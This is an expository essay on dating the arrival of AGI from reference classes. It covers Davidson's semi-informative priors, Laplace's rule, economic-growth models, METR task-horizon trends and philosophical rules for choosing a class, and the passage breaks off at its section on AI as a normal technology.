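# Weighing conflicting reference classes for the arrival of AGI

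## How a reference class is turned into a date for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Forecasters have no settled method for dating its arrival. Some take the outside view, which means they predict from similar past cases without a detailed account of how AI will develop. They might ask how long scientific fields took to reach their stated goals, or how often a new technology has transformed the economy. The past cases they treat as similar form a reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred within that class.

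AGI resembles many things, but only slightly, and those things took very different lengths of time. Two people can therefore both take the outside view, make no mistakes, and arrive at dates centuries apart. They then have to pick one class, combine several, accept a range, or give up on reference classes for this question.

The most detailed attempt to turn reference classes into dates is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson uses the definition of AGI above, and counts either a single program that covers the tasks or a collection of narrower systems that cover them together.

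### Inside and outside views

The usual illustration is a textbook project that Daniel Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take. The guesses clustered around two years, but the book took another eight. After collecting the guesses, Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could not think of a team that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Fox's own guess, minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as everyone else's. He already knew about the other teams but had not thought to use them in his estimate.

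Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method. He claims only that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. Choosing that class properly is most of the problem in forecasting AGI.

The distinction between the inside and outside views goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a technical report for the US Defense Department that called them the "internal" and "external" approaches. A forecaster using the internal approach considers the specific factors and difficulties in a project, while one using the external approach considers how long such projects usually last. The internal approach tends to produce underestimates because a plan can fail in many ways, and even when each is unlikely, people don't intuitively grasp how likely it is that at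 least one will happen. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) later made the same criticism in the now-standard terms, saying that the inside view anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

Kahneman and Tversky's procedure uses both the class average and an expert's intuitive estimate. The expert moves the estimate toward the average, and moves it further if outcomes of that kind are hard to predict. For example, if an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, similar novels average 4,000, and the correlation between such predictions and actual sales is about 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

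They also named some problems that they considered "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record of similar cases. One of their examples was the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukemia. The arrival of AGI looks more like that than like a textbook or a novel. This doesn't rule out the external approach, since they also suggested rephrasing a question until a usable class appears, for instance by asking about percentage cost overruns instead of costs. But they did not promise that their approach would work on questions of this kind.

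### The reference class problem

Even for a novel, the forecaster has to choose a reference class, which could be other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a broad class provides plenty of data about cases that may have little in common with this one, and that narrowing it to close comparisons leaves too few of them.

Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the rates don't determine which class to use. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo at which 99% of the crowd sneaked in without paying, but only 10% of the former Boy Scouts and a third of the Canadians did. The problem is to estimate how likely it is that Alfred, the only Canadian former Boy Scout there, sneaked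 in. All three rates are correct, so counting the crowd again won't settle which to use, and the class that fits Alfred best has no other members from which to estimate a rate.

The problem is easier to handle for someone who makes many predictions. Roth and Tolbert show that if two statistical models disagree about a sizeable share of, say, a hospital's patients, the hospital can use those patients' outcomes to correct at least one of the models. They do not claim that this remedy works for a single prediction, such as when AGI will arrive.

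### From a base rate to a probability

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting, which most people consider the start of the field of AI. Once a year, this person hears how much effort has gone into AI research and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson then asks what probability they should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

He treats the history of the field as a series of trials, each a unit of effort that might have produced AGI. In the simplest version, a trial is a calendar year of sustained research. In others, it is a 1% rise in total researcher-years, or in the computation used for the largest training run. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and the forecaster's estimate of *p* drops each time a trial fails.

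The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the estimated chance of success per trial before any failure has been observed. Forecasters usually derive it from the reference class indirectly, because records of past projects contain little information about success in the very first year. They take the success rate over a longer period and work backwards. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose that researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years. Under his standard settings, the chance of success within the first m trials is m / (N + m − 1), so N has to be 61, since 20/80 is 25%. If the class had shown 5% success within 50 years, N would be about 950. The conversion is more direct when a class consists of events instead of projects. If technologies with an impact like AGI's appear less than once a century, the yearly chance of AGI in particular should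 be below 1/100. A first-trial probability of 1/N also implies an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials.

The start date is the year from which the forecaster counts failures. Davidson mostly uses 1956. He also tries 1945 (the first digital computer), 2000 (roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable) and 1650 (roughly when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning as a system of symbols).

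The remaining input, the number of virtual successes, sets how firmly the forecaster holds the first-trial probability when failures come in. The odd name comes from a bookkeeping device: pretend that the forecaster had already watched some trials before the real ones began. Holding 1/300 with one virtual success is like having seen one success and 299 failures. Holding it with ten is like having seen ten successes and 2,990 failures, which is the same rate with a much longer record behind it, so that a few dozen real failures hardly move it. With v virtual successes, the estimate for the next trial after n failures is

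1 / (N + n/v).

Someone who starts with an estimate of 1/100 and then sees 100 failures would lower it to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/110 with ten, and to 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the last two updates unreasonable. If the yearly chance really were 1/100, a run of 100 failures would have a probability of about 37%, which is surprising enough to justify more than a small cut to the estimate, but not an elevenfold one. He prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes and mostly uses 1, a choice he presents as a judgment about what a sensible update looks like.

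With one virtual success the rest is short. After n failures the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(N + n), so it fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). The trial after that, if it comes to that, fails with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Multiply m of these fractions together and nearly everything cancels, leaving (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1) as the chance that all m trials fail. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

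m / (N + n + m − 1).

Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300, so N is 300. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 passed without AGI, so n is 64. There are 16 years from 2020 to 2036, so m is 16. The formula gives a 16/379, or 4.2%, chance of AGI by 2036.

(That 4.2% is the result, and the first-trial probability is a third of one percent. The two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise helpful guide to the method, gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability. Anyone who put that into the formula would get about 15% by 2036.)

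The history of AI has little effect on the 4.2%. With no failures at all, the same N would have given 16/315, or 5.1%, so sixty-four years without AGI lowered the answer by less than one percentage point. The other inputs matter about as little at this value of N. Moving the start date to 2000 raises the answer to 4.8%, and halving the virtual successes lowers it to 3.6%. But raising N from 50 to 3,000 lowers the answer from 12% to 0.52%, so the argument is almost entirely about N, and therefore about the reference class. Davidson concludes that someone who puts the chance by 2036 well below 5% can't justify that with the field's record of failure. They must have thought, before the field began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

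The assumption that every trial has the same chance is false, as Davidson says. He compared the model with versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those versions give much lower chances early on, but after a few decades their yearly chances are within a factor of two of the original model's. This is because a forecaster who has no idea how many steps remain must allow for the possibility that only one does. A more serious limitation is that the model deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson offers its output as a starting point, to be adjusted using such evidence, and he thought in 2021 that leaving the evidence out made the chances for the next few years too high.

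### Why Laplace's rule gives 20%

A rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace appears to let us estimate the chance of AGI from the record of failure alone, without a reference class. Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He proposed treating every possible value of the daily chance as equally likely at the outset. In the terms above, this means one virtual success and one virtual failure, so the first-trial probability is 1/2 and N = 2.

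With N = 2, the same 64 failures and 16 further years, the formula gives 16/81, or 20%, nearly five times the earlier figure. This is close to the maximum the method can give with these dates and one virtual success, because the 64 failures keep the probability low however optimistic the forecaster was at the start.

Davidson rejects the 50% starting probability because of what it implies about 1956. Someone at Dartmouth who followed Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Nobody who knew anything about ambitious research projects should have believed that. The failures since then don't correct the error. Under Laplace's rule, they are the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year, but there was already reason for doubt in 1956 because big research projects usually take a long time. A forecast that leaves this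 out at the start is still too high in 2020.

Another defect of the rule is that its early forecasts change with the length of a trial, even when nothing about AI does. It gives a 99% chance of AGI in the first decade with monthly trials, 91% with yearly trials, and 83% with two-year trials.

Choosing N from a reference class stops the forecast from depending on the length of a trial. Suppose the class suggests a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years. With yearly trials, N is 181 and the chance by 2036 is 16/260, or 6.2%. With monthly trials, N is 2,161, there have been 768 failures, and 192 trials remain, so the chance is 192/3,120, also 6.2%. The forecast now rests on a claim about the world, that the chance of success in the first 20 years was 10%, and this claim may be wrong.

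### Near-term chances and median dates

The usual single-year forecast is the median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Setting the formula equal to one half and solving for m gives a median wait of N + n − 1 further trials. For N = 300 and n = 64, that is 363 years, which puts the median in 2383.

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 | Median wait from 2020 | Median year |
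|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 65 years | 2085 |
| 1/50 | 12% | 113 years | 2133 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 163 years | 2183 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 363 years | 2383 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1,063 years | 3083 |

Going from 1/100 to 1/1000 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 1.5%, or about seven percentage points, and pushes the median back nine centuries. Both numbers change by a factor of about six. Yet two forecasters who compare medians will think they disagree widely, while they may feel they nearly agree if they compare chances for the next 16 years. Whether the difference in those chances matters depends on what someone plans to do about it.

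The median is also less well supported than the near-term chance, because a median of 2383 assumes another three and a half centuries of research at one trial a year, with the same unknown chance of success each time. The distribution also has a long tail. At N = 300, on Davidson's figures, there is a 33% chance that 600 years of effort from 1956 would not be enough, and an 11% chance that 2,500 years would not. With one virtual success, the average wait is infinite. The dates also change if a trial is defined as a 1% rise in researchers or computation, because a decade of rapid growth then contains many more than ten trials.

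## The dates that different reference classes give

A forecaster might set N using past cases from four areas: technology projects, research effort, world economic growth, and AI progress. Project records directly give a first-trial probability. Growth records and AI trends usually give a date for some other event, such as the year world output explodes, so the forecaster needs a further assumption to connect that event to AGI.

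### Past technology projects

Davidson gets his range for the first-trial probability from four classes of projects and inventions. He calls the argument from each class fairly weak. He chose these classes because he could get a meaningful number from them, not because they resemble AGI most closely, and he thinks a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

The class he finds most relevant is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 past examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. A forecaster who took 75 years as the median wait would set N at 76. But the list includes only goals that somebody reached, which makes research look quicker and more reliable than it is.

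Davidson derives a lower bound of 1/3000 from this class because he thinks it unreasonable to give such a field less than about a 3% chance of success in its first century. His conservative estimate of 1/300, or a 25% chance in the first century, is meant to allow for the missing failures. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, or a 50% chance within 50 years. That is faster than the median on his own list of successes, so the list alone doesn't seem to support it.

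The size of the correction for missing failures depends on how many there were. If there was an equally serious goal that no field reached for every goal that one did, then only a quarter of all the goals were completed within 75 years, and N rises from 76 to 226. With three failures for every success, N is 526. Davidson's 1/300 amounts to assuming about three failures for every two successes. That may well be right, but nobody can work out the true ratio from a list of successes.

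Davidson checks his method against a class of present-day projects. The main reason to give AGI a non-negligible chance is that a serious field is trying to build it, but serious fields are also trying to build many other things, and applying the same reasoning to all of them could predict an absurd number of breakthroughs. He supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and that the expected number completed in a ten-year period should be below 0.5. He concludes that the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. Lowering the expected number to below 0.25 would put the probability below 1/300. He gives very little weight to the exact values of these upper bounds.

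Davidson gets another upper bound from how rarely technological developments have transformed work and society. He assumes that two such developments have happened so far, and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This puts the first-trial probability below 1/130. The class is tiny, and he acknowledges that it may contain no development with an impact comparable to AGI's.

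The last class is notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, studied how long such conjectures stay open, without explicitly choosing them for difficulty. It found that mathematicians have about a 1/170 chance of resolving an open conjecture in the next year of research, which Davidson uses as an estimate of the first-trial probability. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI and considers the class the least informative.

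(There's also a question of how to use the 1/170. AI Impacts' figure is the chance for a conjecture that is still open, however long people have worked on it. If AGI had that chance every year regardless of past failures, the chance over the next ten years would be 5.7%. Davidson's method lowers the estimate after each failure, which brings the ten-year chance down to 4.0%.)

The four classes give conflicting results even within one person's analysis. The optimistic figure of 1/50 is above all the upper bounds. The stricter bound from present-day projects, 1/300, would also rule out the estimate from mathematics.

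If 2026 ends without AGI, 70 yearly trials since 1956 will have failed, and ten will remain before the end of 2036. The chance of success in those ten is then 10/(N + 79), where 1/N is the first-trial probability. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives 7.8%, 1/170 gives 4.0%, 1/300 gives 2.6%, and 1/3000 gives 0.3%. The corresponding median dates are 2145, 2265, 2395 and 5095. These differences come entirely from the choice of class and how the forecaster reads it.

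### Counting effort instead of years

All of these figures are based on the assumption that AGI was as likely to be built in 1957 as in 2025, although far more people were working on AI in 2025 and they had far better computers. Davidson therefore uses other definitions of a trial, under which trials become more frequent when research effort grows quickly.

In one version, a trial is a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years that have gone into AI. He bases this on a standard economic model of research:

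dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how far earlier progress helps or hinders later work. If φ is below 1, A is roughly proportional to a power of the total researcher-years so far, so each 1% rise in that total raises A by a roughly constant percentage. Davidson also assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

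He keeps φ below 1 because the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. If φ had been 1 or more, progress should have sped up.

He then sets the first-trial probability for the new unit so that a field growing at a typical rate would get the same forecast as it did with calendar years. He uses a typical rate of 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. AI seems to have grown faster. He uses the number of peer-reviewed AI papers as a proxy for the number of researchers, and it rose by about 11% a year over the two decades before his report. At that rate, each calendar year contains about 11 trials, compared with about four in a typical field.

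This raises Davidson's central chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, from 4% to 8%. The chance rises less than the number of trials because the number of failed trials before 2020 rises too. The result depends on what growth rate he counts as typical for a research field. If it were 8.6% a year, AI's growth would be less remarkable and the chance would be 5.1%. If AI research grew at only 3% a year, the chance would fall to 3.2%, lower than the calendar-year figure.

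In another version, a trial is a 1% rise in the computation used for the largest training run, so a tenfold increase counts as about 231 trials. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall by a factor of 100 between 2020 and 2036. He assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million in a cautious case and $100 billion in an aggressive one, compared with about $4.6 million for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020. Together with the fall in price, these assumptions give about 770 further trials by 2036 in the cautious case and about 1,470 in the aggressive one.

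To get a first-trial probability for this unit, he has to decide how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research. He uses an OpenAI study of ImageNet, an image-recognition test, which found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. He estimates that total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. With his central first-trial probability, this gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 in the cautious case and 13% in the aggressive one. If one doubling of research were equivalent to one doubling of computation, the figures would be 13% and 22%.

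Davidson's central estimate for computation is 15%. Changing the unit, using the method just described, raises the estimate from 4% to about 10%. He gets the rest of the increase from rough comparisons with the computation in a human lifetime and in evolution, mostly because one of these comparisons starts counting failures much later. In effect, it assumes that nobody could have built AGI before training runs used roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. If that's right, the decades before then contained no real attempts, and the absence of AGI in those decades is weak evidence about how hard it is to build.

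### World economic growth

Economic history gives much earlier dates, though they are dates for an economic event. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model to estimates of gross world product, the value of the world's annual output, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period the economy grew faster as it got larger, so its doubling time tended to get shorter, whereas exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. A curve of that kind reaches infinity at a definite date.

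Roodman added random shocks to the model, partly hoping they would make the infinity avoidable, but they did not. Starting from 2019, the fitted model makes an explosion practically certain, with a median year of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years on either side. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still gives a median of 2047. Roodman presents the model there as an outside view that challenges a reasonable inside view, in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up.

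Output can't become infinite, and Roodman doesn't expect it to. He reads the date as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse. When he added natural resources to a simpler version of the model, explosive growth used them up and output crashed.

The model also fits parts of the record badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model predicts from earlier history, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicts. Roodman recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues similarly fitted a curve to world population, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

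In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into periods with different growth rates. He estimates that the economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and about every 909 years under farming. In the version he prefers, the doubling time under industry is heading toward about six years. If the change to the next period brings a similar speed-up, the economy would double about every two weeks.

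To date that change, Hanson has to decide what the different eras have in common. If each era ends after output has doubled a similar number of times, his preferred model gives 1976 or 1996, both of which have passed. He gets 2072 by comparing with a much older era, the growth of animal brains before humans. Counting only the growth of an era's own sector while it dominates the economy gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. His alternative model, which adds the different kinds of growth together, gives dates from 1963 to 2162. He repeated the argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, writing that the next transition is either overdue or due by around 2075.

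Hanson also checked his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 only. His preferred model then predicted that industry would come to dominate in about 2060, compared with 2020 when fitted to the full record. He concluded that the method is worse at predicting dates than growth rates. His wording also became more cautious. The May 2000 version of the paper said the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. The final wording, quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, is that it "could see" one, and the abstract of Hanson (2000) says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

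Getting from fast growth to AGI takes a further argument. Hanson argues that a dramatic improvement in one industry could not speed up the whole economy that much, because each industry is only a small part of it. Human labor is different, since wages directly account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that could do most mental work would remove a shortage that affects almost everything. He expected these machines to be detailed computer copies of human brains. Roodman also names AI as the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, but his model has no separate measure of AI.

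Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by roughly 20–30% a year. Such AI would cause fast growth by definition, but fast growth could have another cause. AGI could also exist for some years before the economy responded. If AGI causes the growth explosion, it has to arrive first, so 2047 would be closer to a latest date for AGI than a best guess. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson notes that the model gives an even chance of annual growth reaching 30% by 2043, which is a more useful date here than the year of infinite output.

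Economic history can also give late dates. In a review of timeline models, Epoch AI describes one that builds on Hanson's work but treats the number of doublings before the next transition as highly uncertain. Epoch AI's figures for that model are an 8% chance of transformative or general AI by 2050 and 21% by 2100. These figures require an extra assumption about how likely AI is to cause the next transition or to follow soon after it. Someone who starts from Hanson's eras can therefore conclude either that the transition is overdue or that AGI will probably not arrive this century.

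All of this rests on very poor data, especially for ancient times. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had built such a model conceded that elaborate mathematics didn't obviously give more insight than informal argument.

### AI's own progress

Forecasters can also use AI's past progress as the reference class and estimate how long it will take to reach AGI at the same pace. To do this, they need a measure of progress and some idea of the level on that measure at which AGI arrives.

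One model in Epoch AI's review counts discoveries at least as significant as LSTMs, a type of neural network designed to retain information over long sequences, and fits a straight line to their number since 1945. Nobody knows how many such insights AGI requires, so the model uses a probability distribution over the share that researchers have already found. It gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median arrival date after the year 3000. These probabilities may be too high if the easiest discoveries came first, and are too low if discoveries speed up as more researchers join the field.

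METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software and related technical work. A system's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this horizon doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, and every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% time horizon.

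*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) lists a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. Any date for AGI based on the trend in these horizons therefore requires extrapolating beyond the range METR can currently test.

The choice of threshold is at least as uncertain. *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence, used METR's trend to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding work much faster and more cheaply. One of its forecasters set the threshold at tasks that take a human about six weeks, and another set it at tasks that take ten years.

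Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the 50% horizon would reach six weeks of full-time work in 2027 and ten years in 2029 if it doubled every four months. If it doubled every seven months, those dates would be 2028 and 2032. The dates would be earlier if the true starting point was above 16 hours, and later if the forecaster required an 80% success rate, as *AI 2027* did.

Even then, these are dates for success on tasks like METR's, which cover only part of what AGI must do. A forecaster who thinks coding is the hard part might use them as dates for AGI with little change. Someone who thinks AI will need much longer to learn other kinds of work could accept the trend and still expect AGI decades later.

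### The dates side by side

The percentages for the project classes assume that 2026 ends without AGI, and they count yearly trials from 1956. The percentages for research effort are Davidson's, as of 2020. His 4% for calendar years and the 2.6% for past goals both use a first-trial probability of 1/300. His figure is higher mainly because it covers the 16 years from 2020 to the end of 2036, while the other covers the ten years from the end of 2026.

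| Reference class or trend | Kind of figure | Chance or date |
|---|---|---|
| Past goals of scientific fields (1/50) | Optimistic estimate | 7.8% by 2036 |
| Past goals of scientific fields (1/300) | Conservative estimate | 2.6% by 2036 |
| Past goals of scientific fields (1/3000) | Lower bound | Above 0.3% by 2036 |
| Technologies that fields are now trying to build (1/100) | Upper bound | Below 5.6% by 2036 |
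| Transformative developments (1/130) | Upper bound | Below 4.8% by 2036 |
| Mathematical conjectures (1/170) | Estimate | 4.0% by 2036 |
| Research effort in calendar years | Central estimate | 4% by 2036 |
| Research effort in researcher-years | Central estimate | 8% by 2036 |
| Research effort in training computation | Central estimate | 15% by 2036 |
| Accelerating world output | Median year of economic explosion | 2047 (range 2031–2063) |
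| Sequence of growth modes, preferred model | Sample dates for the next mode | 1976, 1996 or 2072 if eras have similar growth in output |
| Growth modes with uncertain waiting times | Chance of transformative or general AI | 8% by 2050, 21% by 2100 |
| Insights in AI research | Chance of transformative or general AI | 8% by 2050, 15% by 2100 |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Date of reaching a six-week horizon | 2027–2028 |
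| Length of tasks AI can complete | Date of reaching a ten-year horizon | 2029–2032 |

### Why the dates differ

Much of the spread comes from the units forecasters use to measure effort or progress. Hunting lasted about two million years, farming several thousand, and industry a few hundred so far. A forecaster who counted years would see little reason to expect the industrial era to end soon. Hanson counts doublings of the economy. In IEEE Spectrum he counted nine for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, so by his measure the industrial era has already lasted about as long as the others. The models of AI's own progress differ for a similar reason. One assumes that roughly the same number of insights is added each year, while the other assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete grows by the same factor each year.

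If past ambitious goals took similar numbers of researcher-years but very different numbers of calendar years, that would be a good reason to count researcher-years. Davidson mentions data of this kind as one possible way to set the first-trial probability, but he derives the probability from the calendar-year figure instead. His 8% is therefore based on the old reference class, adjusted for AI's unusually fast growth, rather than on a separate record of how much research past goals required.

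The start date matters most when the first-trial probability is high. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, Davidson puts the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 at 12% if he counts failures from 2000 and 8.9% if he counts them from 1956. If he counts them from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, the chance is 0.22%.

The last figure is based on weighting ancient and modern years equally, which makes little sense because technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 trials, and the chance rises to between 4% and 5%.

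Forecasters also differ in which cases they include and what they infer from them. Davidson's 11 goals are all successes, while AI Impacts looked at how long conjectures remain open, so its figure takes into account the years in which nobody succeeded. The growth models rest on even fewer cases. Davidson assumes that history contains two transformative developments, uses them to estimate how often such changes happen, and concludes that they are rare, which sets an upper limit on the chance of AGI. Hanson also counts two transitions since hunting began, but he looks at how much growth came before each one and concludes that the next may be overdue.

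Some of the conflict arises because the forecasts concern different events. In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform humans at every task and when all labor would be automated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports median dates of 2047 for the first event and 2116 for the second. The 69-year gap is larger than most people would expect, since machines that could do every task better than humans should also be able to do every job. Even for a single definition, how the survey framed the question could move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

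Agreeing on a definition would therefore remove only some of the disagreement. The project classes in the table all use the same definition of AGI, start date and unit of time, but their probabilities of AGI by 2036 still range from 0.3% to 7.8%. Sarma and colleagues find that experts with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, also often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

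## The case for choosing one best class

Some of the comparisons behind those dates are much weaker than others. Proving a theorem is not much like building a machine, and the spread of farming may have little to do with software. A forecaster who thinks so may want to pick the class that fits AGI best and base the whole forecast on it, because adding poor comparisons would only reduce the influence of a good one.

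The best support for this approach comes from small everyday forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they said they had also finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past. Their forecasts would have been better if they had repeated that answer and ignored every reason why this essay would be different. In another study, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas.

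Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, accepts a single class in these cases because a student's next essay resembles the past ones about as closely as they resemble one another. He compares the forecast to drawing another ball from the same barrel. People disagree about which reference class to use for AGI, and philosophers and lawyers have proposed rules for settling such disputes.

### Rules for choosing a class

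The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who coined the phrase "reference class problem", recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts this rule but says forecasters should narrow a class only by features that are relevant to the outcome. For example, a driver judging whether it is safe to go should consider the color of the traffic light but not the color of the car ahead.

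Reichenbach's rule faces the trade-off that Kahneman and Tversky noted between close comparisons and plentiful ones. In one of Franklin's examples, a camera shows 18 of 20 cars going through a red light. The estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With 1,800 of 2,000 cars, it would run from about 89% to 91%. Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many cases, so estimates quickly become less reliable as the class narrows.

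Narrowing the reference class for AGI quickly leaves no cases. Davidson found 11 past examples of ambitious technologies that a serious field had set out to build, but only two developments that transformed work and society. Farming and industry are the usual candidates for those two, and no scientific field set out to build either. A forecaster who wants both features must therefore give one up, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which.

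Franklin recognizes this difficulty. He thinks the right class is the one defined by all the relevant features together. If that class is too small and the wider ones conflict, he calls the problem unsolved and says that any combination of the conflicting estimates is unreliable. People can then only argue about which feature matters more. Sales records can help settle such an argument about houses, but for AGI someone would need a long list of past research goals, including those nobody reached, with the features of each and the time it took. Davidson's 11 successes are far too few. If a researcher tested 20 features that had nothing to do with completion time, and each had an independent 5% chance of looking relevant by luck, at least one would look relevant 64% of the time.

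The law professor Edward Cheng is more optimistic. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009), he imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants her risk before the spill to look low, so her lawyers compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes and compares her with smokers. Both comparisons are reasonable, so common sense does little to help the jury choose between them.

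Cheng's solution is to treat the choice as one of model selection, the statistical problem of deciding how complicated a model should be. A class that is too narrow corresponds to an overfitted model, which mistakes accidents in the data for real patterns. A class that is too broad corresponds to a model that misses real patterns. Statisticians have formulas for balancing these errors. A common one is the Akaike information criterion,

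AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities the model estimates and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded outcomes. The model with the lower score wins.

Suppose seven of ten past software projects succeeded, and three of ten other projects did. A model with one success rate for all 20 projects scores 29.7, and a model with separate rates for the two groups scores 28.4. Lower scores are better, so the narrower classes are the better choice. If six software projects and four others had succeeded, the model with separate rates would have scored 30.9, and a single class would have been better.

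This method works only if the rival models predict the same outcomes. The classes people propose for AGI consist of different kinds of data, such as project completion times, growth in world output, and the length of tasks that AI systems can do, so there is no common set of outcomes on which to score them. The penalty for complexity also does little to stop a forecaster who already knows what date each class gives from drawing the boundaries with those dates in mind.

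Cheng doesn't claim to have solved the problem outside court. He says that nobody knows how to find the single best model of a phenomenon, but that a court needs only to decide which side has proposed the better class. Someone forecasting AGI has no opposing lawyer to limit the choice to two. (Franklin considers Cheng's method workable, though he says its theoretical basis is disputed and that other approaches are about as credible.)

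In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every account of probability informative enough to guide anyone faces some version of the reference class problem. People had seen it as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as a frequency within a class. But someone who calculates probabilities by counting equally possible cases has to decide how to divide up the possibilities, and someone who treats a probability of AGI as a degree of belief has to decide which known frequency the belief should follow. They could require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, but then a 1% chance of AGI by 2036 would be as acceptable as a 90% chance.

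Hájek proposes making every probability relative to a condition. AGI then has one probability given that a serious field is trying to build it and another given that it would begin a new era of growth, and the two don't contradict each other. He concedes that this doesn't settle what people should believe in the individual case. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that calling probabilities credences leaves open which objective facts should constrain them.

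### AI as a normal technology

People who forecast AI choose classes anyway, and they give reasons for their choices. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy as other general-purpose technologies have, which people eventually use throughout the economy, but over decades.

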